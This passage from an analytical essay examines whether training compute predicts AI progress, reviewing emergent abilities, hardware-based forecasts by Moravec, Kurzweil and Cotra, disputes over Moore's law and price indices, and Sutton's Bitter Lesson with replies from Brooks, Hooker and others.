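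Gwern had already conceded much of this in 2020. He extended GPT-3's curve and estimated that up to a thousand times more compute would reduce its loss by about 30 per cent, but he said he did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

He has since named some abilities in advance. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that the largest vision models would become robust to images altered to fool them. In a 2025 note, he marked this as not yet proven. He also suggested that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, but his reasons included better search methods as well as more compute. He did not give an amount of compute at which either prediction should count as wrong.

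Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure the right things. A person's IQ score is useful to psychologists because it correlates with performance on many other tasks, but researchers can't assume that the same correlations hold for a language model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin don't conclude that models lack abilities, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers. They recommend using several scoring rules and publishing predictions before running an experiment. For example, a developer could announce, before training a model with 10^27 FLOP, that it will solve at least half of a particular set of problems.

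Their argument works against a general promise of new abilities, but a promise could instead name specific ones. Following Schaeffer and colleagues, they call an ability "emergent" only if it is unpredictable. Gwern's hypothesis doesn't require that. If someone learned to predict which abilities come with more compute, those abilities would no longer be emergent in this sense, but the claim that compute brings them would be easier to test and better supported.

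No model's failure can prove that scale alone will never produce some ability, because a larger model might still succeed. PaLM, for example, passed the Word in Context test despite the suspicion that one-directional models could not. Sceptics can at least make their claim precise by naming a test and an amount of compute.

### Predicting scores from compute

Smooth improvement in per-step accuracy does not guarantee a good forecast of the score that users care about, because long tasks magnify small errors in the forecast. A forecaster might measure per-step accuracy in small models, extend the curve and calculate the score of a larger model. If the forecaster expects a per-step accuracy of 0.98 and the model achieves 0.96, the predicted success rate on a fifty-step task would be 36 per cent and the actual rate would be 13 per cent.

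The evidence on training compute is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that compute was closely linked to scores among frontier models but much less closely across all models. Their regression explained the scores of existing models but did not predict which new abilities a larger model would have.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made and tested forecasts for inference compute. They studied ten AI models working for long periods on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code and proving theorems. They fitted curves to the early scores in each record and used the curves to predict later scores. On one of the two benchmarks, they used results from the first eight hours to predict those at ten and twelve hours.

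Their formula multiplies the odds of a score by 2^κ each time the running time doubles. The odds are the score divided by its distance from 100 per cent, and κ depends on the model and the type of task. If κ were 0.5 (an invented value), one doubling would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 59 per cent, but a score of 90 per cent only to about 93. Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's starting point and κ partly from its results on 29 other benchmarks.

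The typical error of their forecasts was 2.31 points on a scale of 100. Simply assuming that each model would stay at its last early score gave an error of 3.10 points, so the curves helped, though not hugely. (The curves also explained about 84 per cent of the variation in later scores, but some of that success comes from the fact that models which were ahead early usually stayed ahead.)

Running time alone would have been a poor predictor. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then diverged. Across the ten types of task, the average share of models still improving fell from 83 per cent in the first interval to 48 per cent in the last, even though average scores kept rising. Zheng and colleagues show that people can make testable predictions about what extra compute will do, at least over short distances and for tasks already on the list. They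 did not try to predict whether an ability that nobody had thought to test would appear, which is the case Rushing and Gomez-Lavin had in mind.

### A cause can be a poor measure

Defenders who appeal to emergent abilities strengthen the claim that compute drives progress but weaken the claim that it is a good proxy for progress. If a tenfold increase in compute sometimes brings a surprising new ability and sometimes brings nothing that users notice, forecasters may learn little about the next model from its compute, even if compute caused every one of those abilities. The causal claim also calls for caution, because the two models with nearly equal compute had different results on 14 tasks owing to their data and design.

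Critics who cite Schaeffer and colleagues face the reverse difficulty. If abilities improve smoothly with scale and only look sudden because of how they are scored, compute is a better indicator of progress. Critics can still argue that compute measures the wrong thing, but not on the grounds that new abilities appear unpredictably.

The evidence gives limited support to the claim that more compute is sufficient. PaLM's success on the Word in Context benchmark shows that more compute can be enough even where experts suspected that the model's design was the obstacle. But Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 scored no better than chance, and warned that an ability may appear and then stop improving before it reaches a useful level.

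## The record of forecasts drawn from hardware curves

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the falling price of computing to estimate when machines will match human intelligence. Some of their dates have passed, so people can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### From the retina to the 2020s

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published some of the best-known forecast dates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers got access to faster computers. To turn this into a date, he needed to know how much calculation the brain does, how much a dollar buys, and how fast that amount is growing.

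He estimated the brain's calculation from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs do similar work. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

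The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once a computer that fast cost about $1,000. He extended the trend in computing per dollar and expected such a computer before 2030.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling from the retina to the brain. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 10^12. As a cross-check, he noted that Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and a different estimate for the brain would only have required assuming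 a different one.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, with funding like that of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
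| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on funding that never came. Between the last two forecasts, the target became a hundred times harder, requiring ten times the calculation for a tenth of the price. The date hardly moved because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001, he wrote, it was doubling every year. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but thought another technology would then take over, as integrated circuits had taken over from single transistors and transistors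 from vacuum tubes. The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why the new technology should improve at the old rate.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The forecasts depended heavily on the doubling time, because a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, but by about twenty if it doubles every three years.

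They also depended on software. Kurzweil expected much of it to come from scientists learning how the brain works, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called this part of his forecast more controversial than the hardware part.

### What doubles in Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known of these curves. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at a European Commission institute in Seville, argued that the law had lasted so long partly because people kept changing what it referred to.

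In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips anyone could make, and predicted a doubling every two years. During the 1980s other people settled on eighteen months, a figure Moore later denied giving. Writers then applied the doubling to the power of a processor instead of the number of transistors, and finally to the computing power a fixed sum buys.

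Each change brought in a new assumption. A computer's speed depends on its memory and software as well as its processor, and varies by task. Tuomi reports that in the early 1990s, manufacturers tuned their compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) so well to a standard speed test that parts of the test mostly measured the compiler writers' skill.

Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid", but his own transistor counts are very close to Moore's revised rate overall. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 24 and a half months. The popular eighteen-month version is far off, predicting about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4 had. The pace was also uneven. Tuomi found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months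 after the mid-1980s and 54 months for the early Pentium chips, before growth sped up as Intel moved memory onto the processor.

Tuomi turned to Kurzweil's charts in a second essay, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003). A press release by Emerson (2003), *Technological Acceleration*, announced a debate between the two men at Stanford University that September. Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003), arguing that the doubling time depends on what people choose to measure, but that every series is exponential.

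He was roughly right over several decades but not over shorter periods, because an exponential trend needs a steady growth rate and many of these series lack one. The speed ratings of Intel's processors stalled for about three and a half years after 1982. Microprocessor prices, corrected for quality, fell by 12 per cent in 1988 and by 66 per cent in 1995. A long-range forecast can still hold if such swings average out, but there is no guarantee that the next thirty years will have the same average as the last thirty.

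In the same reply, Kurzweil conceded a point that matters more for AI, which is that many uses of computers improve only linearly while the hardware improves exponentially. His example was chess. Each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine, so doubling its speed adds a roughly fixed amount of playing strength.

### How much cheaper computing became

Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed most about prices. Kurzweil compared a computer from 1967 with one from 2003 and found that computing power per dollar had doubled about every 19 months, a roughly seven-millionfold gain. Tuomi cited economists whose price indices fell far more slowly.

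These indices are quality-adjusted. A typical desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978 but was far better, so a plain average of prices would show almost no progress. Economists correct for this mainly by following the price of one unchanged model from year to year (the matched-model method) or by comparing many models on sale and estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory (a hedonic index).

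A hedonic index usually falls more slowly than the price of a calculation. Suppose buyers pay 40 per cent more for a computer that is twice as fast. If next year's computer is twice as fast at the same price, the price of a calculation halves, but the quality-adjusted price falls by only 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4), because buyers pay only 40 per cent more for double the speed.

The table sets three of the indices Tuomi cited, all for 1972 to 1984, beside Kurzweil's comparison.

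| Measure | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's two machines, 1967 and 2003 | 35% | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Hedonic index for processors | 19.2% | 3.3 years | 32 years |
| A second quality-adjusted index | 13.8% | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| Matched-model index for processors | 8.5% | 7.8 years | 78 years |

Two respectable methods gave halving times of 3.3 and 7.8 years for the same kind of product over the same period. Tuomi converts yearly price falls to halving times incorrectly, because he calculates how long a price rising at the same rate would take to double. A price that falls by 20 per cent a year halves in 37 months, not the 45 he gives. The error matters most for desktop computers in the late 1990s, whose quality-adjusted prices fell by about 41 per cent a year. Tuomi put their halving time at 24 months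 and treated this as evidence against the eighteen-month version of Moore's law, but the correct figure is about 16 months.

Kurzweil objected that the economists' adjustments credit only a small part of the improvement in the machines. That is a good objection for his purpose, because his argument and Moravec's depend on how many operations $1,000 will buy, whatever buyers think the operations are worth. But counting operations is not enough to measure how much better off computer users have become, and the economists' indices come closer to measuring that. Even so, as Tuomi acknowledges, a hedonic index captures the value of improvements in known features but misses the gain when a new product lets people do something they could not do before.

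### One curve for the whole of technology

Kurzweil applied his law to technology in general, and even to biological evolution. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought this extrapolated one industry's record to fields that had nothing like it. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with his grandmother's, which lasted from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology and the arrival of the birth-control pill.

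The comparison depends on which inventions are listed, and his own generation would compare better if the list gave more space to medical scanners and mobile phones. It still shows that a person can live through an enormous rise in computing power without noticing a similar acceleration elsewhere.

Nordmann's second example, a forecast about brain-computer interfaces, is easier to check. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through such an interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the limit was the user's concentration, which the trend ignored. No such device existed by then. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reported 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

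Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a related objection to AI in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware would not be enough because somebody has to write the software, and software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of how human thought works. They expected that understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil answered that the brain's design cannot be that complicated, since the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

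Neither side anticipated how the software would be developed. Language models learned to write, translate and program from huge amounts of text, without a theory of human thought or a copy of the brain's design. This counts heavily against the claim that such a theory had to come first. But it does not vindicate the forecasts drawn from hardware curves, because researchers still had to find network designs and training methods that could use the extra computing power.

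### Cotra's biological anchors

By 2020 forecasters were treating better methods as a separate input. Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did so in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train it, which requires that:

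S × H × A ≥ R

S is the money somebody will spend on one training run, and H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. R is the training compute the system would need with 2020 methods, and A is the factor by which later methods reduce that need.

R is the hardest to estimate. Cotra took the brain's computing power to be about 10^15 FLOP per second and spread her probability over six "anchors", or ways of getting from biology to a training requirement:

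- A lifetime of human learning, about a billion seconds of brain activity, comes to 10^24 FLOP. She gave this anchor 5 per cent.
- Three anchors assume a neural network that takes about as much computing power to run as a brain, with the amount of training data extrapolated from existing networks. They differ in how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well, from seconds to years. Together they received 65 per cent.
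- One anchor sets the number of parameters by the amount of information in the human genome. It received 10 per cent.
- The last anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. It also received 10 per cent, and Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were too low.

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, and that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

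Cotra's hardware input has held up well, but the input for better methods has held up badly. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) of Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* that FLOP per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for graphics chips (the kind most used for AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. Over six years, Cotra's rate reduces the compute needed about fivefold, while the rate in the 2024 paper reduces it about five-hundredfold. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also attributed most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress.

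Cotra had already revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), which moved the median to about 2040, mostly for reasons unrelated to chips. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that developers could train it on shorter tasks than she had assumed. She also accounted for new research showing that large networks need more training data than her report had allowed for, which by itself would have made the forecast later.

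Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, thought that better inputs could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he put Cotra's report in the same tradition as Moravec's forecasts. He argued that an AI system need not use computation the way a brain does, so the brain's total is very weak evidence of what the system will need. Cotra's estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude, from the computation of one human lifetime to that of evolution, which suggests that biology did little to narrow the answer. But readers of her report could at least see which input to correct when new evidence came in, which they cannot do with a single hardware curve.

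### Which dates have held up by late 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second at ordinary precision. The card still needs a computer around it and is less versatile than the general-purpose machine Moravec had in mind, but its speed is very close to the 10^14 he predicted 24 years earlier.

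Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. According to a list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computer magazine, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. The RTX 4090 graphics card delivers about a hundredth of that at ordinary precision, and still falls short at the lower precision that AI programs often use. In the same list, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a thousand times the power of the brain by 2030, which would now require around a hundred-thousandfold increase in four years. He reported a doubling time of one year in 2001 and expected it to keep shrinking. For graphics chips it was two and a half years, so Tuomi's doubts about a steady law were justified on this point.

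The forecasts about intelligence are harder to score. Computerwoche also lists a forecast that computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, which nobody has done. By the early 2000s, supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's 1980s figure for the brain, but nothing like human intelligence followed. Moravec could fairly reply that AI researchers did not get to use those machines. But the largest training runs now use at least a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP in Cotra's lifetime anchor, and robots still lack the ordinary physical skills of an adult.

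Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would overtake people. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did overtake people in the lowlands and foothills first. They then did so in conversation, a large part of social interaction, well before hand-eye coordination, probably because the internet held an enormous supply of written conversation and no similar record of hand movements.

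One of Moravec's less famous predictions was even better. He expected large computers "at the factory" to process big sets of training examples, after which companies would copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now work in much this way. This also explains why $1,000 computers were a poor guide to timing, since the most capable systems came from companies willing to spend many millions of dollars on a single training run.

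The dates of the boldest forecasts have not yet arrived. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will match every human ability by 2029, and he expects people to become a billion times more intelligent by 2045 by merging with machines. Cotra's original median is more than twenty years away. If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true, it will be even though his hardware curve predicted much faster progress than occurred and the software came from an approach he did not expect.

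## What the history of AI research shows about compute and ideas

Moravec and Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match people, while Sutton, in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, used it to explain which kinds of AI research succeed. The essay contains no data, but the records of its first example, chess, are good enough to test its argument.

### Four cases and a general rule

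According to Sutton, AI researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If it did, building in what people know about the task would be almost the only way to improve a program. But computing gets much cheaper in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Programs that can use the extra power then overtake those that rely on their designers' knowledge, and Sutton gives four examples of this.

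| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search on special hardware |
| Go | Features of the game, so that the program would need less search | Search, combined with learning from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Hidden Markov models (a statistical method), and later deep learning |
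| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks that learn their own features |

Sutton writes that in each field, the built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning. Search means trying out many possible moves or solutions, and learning means adjusting a program to fit data or experience. He thinks both methods keep outperforming built-in knowledge because they can use almost any amount of computation.

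Sutton compares ideas that put people's knowledge of a task into a program with ideas that let the program discover that knowledge. He says the two need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and researchers become attached to their own approach. People sometimes shorten his argument to the slogan that only compute matters. He encourages this a little by writing that the only thing that matters in the long run is "the leveraging of computation". But leveraging computation also takes ideas, because somebody has to find the methods that improve with more of it.

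### Chess as a test

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) shows how quickly the number of evaluations grows. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes a million. IBM's Deep Blue had 480 specialised processors and could examine 200 million positions a second. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to search rather than chess knowledge, though IBM's team also gave it a good deal of chess knowledge, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

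DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero judged each position with a neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than the hand-written formula Stockfish used at the time, so it did more than a thousandth of Stockfish's calculation during the match. Before the match, DeepMind had also run 5,000 of Google's AI chips for about nine hours to generate the games AlphaZero learned from, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

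People who credit computing power for AI progress and people who credit ideas can both cite AlphaZero. It replaced human chess knowledge with search and learning, as Sutton would have predicted. But running an older program on the same 5,000 chips would not have produced AlphaZero's judgement of positions. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network to their fast search in 2020, and by 2024 they had removed the last of the hand-written formulas for judging positions.

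Running a new program on an old computer is one way to separate the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), a post on an online forum, estimated that the chess program Stockfish could match Deep Blue on a 486-DX4, a desktop processor from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put Stockfish at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and about 3,000 on a typical PC processor from 1997. No human chess player has ever had an Elo rating above 2,882. Hippke concluded that better programs had saved about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

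Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* reports that in 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament at grandmaster level.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran the opposite test, an old program on a new machine. The program, Rebel 6, played Stockfish 1,000 times and lost every game. The result can't show how much weaker Rebel 6 was, because a program much stronger than Rebel 6 could also have lost every game.

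Tests of new programs on old machines probably overstate the contribution of ideas. Stockfish's developers check proposed changes by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994, so part of the program's strength on an old processor comes from modern hardware. Hippke also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could have used but hardly anybody had at the time. Programs that rely on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional programs do, so some of the newer ideas are useful only with plenty of compute.

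Gwern describes a similar contest outside chess, in SAT solving, which is the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. New software on old computers narrowly beat old software on new computers. Software and hardware each contributed about half of the improvement since 2000.

### How much exponential growth bought

Thompson and colleagues instead used historical records of how well programs performed and how much computing power each one used, and fitted a line through the results. Their figures for three fields are below.

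| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times more | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 51% | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute. Kurzweil had already conceded this for chess, where a gain of 1,000 Elo points would take about 14,000 times the computing power. Weather forecasting shows the same pattern over a longer period. The American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

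For chess and Go, the pattern depends partly on the rating scale, because an Elo difference is a logarithm of the odds. A program that is 242 points stronger than its former self should score about four points for every one its former self scores, and with a hundred times the computing power it should score about sixteen. The returns look much better when measured in odds than in Elo points. This doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where temperature errors are measured in degrees, a linear scale.

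The last column of the table does not separate the contributions of compute and ideas. Suppose faster computers added 20 Elo points every year and better programs added another 20. Because the two causes rose together, a line fitted to ratings and computing power would attribute all 40 points to compute and explain 100 per cent of the variation. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that compute's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also measured computing power in chess by positions examined per second. Faster code would have raised that figure on the same hardware, and AlphaZero would have appeared to use very little compute.

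In defence of a causal reading, they point to experiments in the fields studied. Weather forecasters, for instance, run a calculation for twice as long to find out whether a machine twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such experiments show that more compute helps, but not that better methods contributed only the 12 per cent that compute leaves unexplained in chess. Hippke's tests suggest that better methods contributed much more. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, needing 100 to 1,000 times less compute is worth roughly 480 to 730 points. Chess programs gained about 38 points a year, or some 750 in twenty years, so by this rough estimate better programs account for more than half of the gain since Deep Blue.

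The lower figure for Go fits its history. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and nobody could write a good formula for judging a Go position. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which made Go programs much stronger. It judges a position by playing many games from it to the end, partly at random, and mostly explores the moves that turn out well. Ten years later AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat the champion Lee Sedol, using roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. Sutton writes that earlier work based on human knowledge proved irrelevant, or worse, once programmers applied search "effectively at scale". But for decades nobody knew how to search effectively in Go, and programmers needed a new algorithm as well as faster machines to do it.

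### Where the human design went

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still depended on human ingenuity and that researchers had only changed where they applied it. His main example was convolutional neural networks, which had transformed image recognition. These networks apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People designed this feature because they knew objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

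People also choose the network's overall design, plan its training and label its training pictures. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI now succeeds without them. He wanted comparisons to count everything a system requires, including human work and energy.

Sutton had already mentioned that vision networks build in convolution, so the two men mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether a little general knowledge counts against the lesson. Telling a network that objects can appear anywhere takes far less human effort than describing the edges and shapes of every kind of object, and the same design works for cats, tumours and road signs. But even general assumptions can fail. Walton (2025) points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, which suits convolution, but that in a QR code they don't help to predict one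 another. Attention, a more flexible method that can relate distant parts of an image, handles such patterns better. Sutton might see convolution as one more piece of human knowledge that helps until a more general method replaces it.

Rezaee (2026) offers more recent support for Brooks in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised designs for data such as tables, graphs and protein structures. Language models did well when there were very few examples, but Rezaee found no evidence that they could replace specialised designs in general. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried text alone, found it insufficient, and put specialised structure back in. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated".

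The review also describes a counterexample, TabPFN, a model for tables that competes strongly even though it gets most of its assumptions from training on many artificial tasks and not from a design tailored to one kind of data. Language models may therefore have struggled because they learned from text, and a general method that learns from more suitable data could still win.

Brooks argued that slowing improvements in chips and rising power consumption made Sutton's approach impractical, but the compute used to train the largest models kept growing because companies bought far more chips. His complaint that only very large companies could afford such training has held up well.

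### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats cheaper computation as useful to any sufficiently general method, but a computer that is fast for one method may be slow for another. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the slow acceptance of deep neural networks. Training them relies on backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error so that training can correct it. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. But deep networks were not widely accepted until the 2010s.

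Hooker attributes most of the delay to the central processor, or CPU, the main chip in an ordinary computer. A CPU can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it works through them largely one after another and can exchange only a limited amount of data with memory at a time. Running a neural network mostly involves huge numbers of simple multiplications that a machine could do at the same time. Researchers had called for suitable machines since the early 1980s, but most of the specialized machines that companies built were for LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to AI based on logical rules. A few companies made chips for neural networks, but these chips had too few customers to survive.

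Video games created the market for graphics processors, or GPUs, which draw pictures by carrying out many simple operations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and the next year another team did the same task with only two CPU cores and four GPUs.

A count of FLOP does not show whether the hardware suits a particular method. The world's computers became vastly more powerful between the 1960s and the 2000s, but neural networks benefited little until researchers had a chip that suited them. Hardware may not explain the whole delay, because large collections of pictures to learn from also became available only in the 2000s, through the internet. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

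Her argument also raises a doubt about Sutton's four cases. If researchers abandon ideas that run badly on existing chips, the history of AI will show wins for methods that use a lot of compute, but only for those that happened to suit the chips. Hooker gives capsule networks, a design for computer vision, as a possible recent loser. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for standard neural networks. Nobody knows whether they would have done better on their own chips, and making a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models. Chipmakers are optimising for the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and this may hold back text diffusion, in which a model gradually refines a whole passage of text.

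*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, which would give manufacturers a reason to make those chips.

### Language models and the lesson's limits

Sutton doubts that large language models confirm the bitter lesson, though many people regard them as its best confirmation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn to imitate what people have written. In his view, they lack real goals and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

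Gwern had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-3, which he took as evidence that scaling up a simple, general method works. Both readings are possible because language models learn from internet text, which is human knowledge that no programmer built into the system by hand. Developers now also train these models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, which is closer to what Sutton recommends. So even if the models keep improving, people could still disagree about which side of his contrast they belong on.

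The economist Brad DeLong accepts that compute and general methods keep producing the best results. But in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), he asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for that lesson to apply, and what researchers should do about the others.

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) calls the lesson a "Stable Regime theorem". A large model can keep learning finer details of chess or proteins because the rules of chess and the physics of proteins don't change. In changing fields such as medical practice and financial markets, it may learn patterns that soon stop being true. Lukas thinks simple models with inputs chosen by experts are safer in such fields.

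In one of his tests, he trained a neural network and a simple statistical model to predict deaths in intensive care, using data on patients from 2008 to 2014, and then applied both to patients from 2017 to 2019. He scored each model by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived. The network's score fell from 0.954 to 0.760 on the later patients, while the simple model's went from 0.733 to 0.739.

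Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because it was more stable. But the network was still slightly more accurate on the later patients, so a hospital might prefer it. Part of the network's drop in accuracy may also have come from memorising the patients it trained on, which would have hurt it even if medicine had not changed. Lukas also compared simple and complex models across 15 fields and reports that his rule picked the better kind in 13. He calls this comparison exploratory, and for the changing fields he again judged models by their stability. The comparison excluded language modelling, where he accepts that complex models clearly win. His warning about changing conditions is sensible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that Sutton's lesson fails there.

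*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system which concentrates limited resources on a few tasks will beat one that spreads them over many. This need not conflict with Sutton's view, because he recommends general methods, and a general method can produce a specialized system. For example, DeepMind used the same method to train AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

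### The limits of four examples

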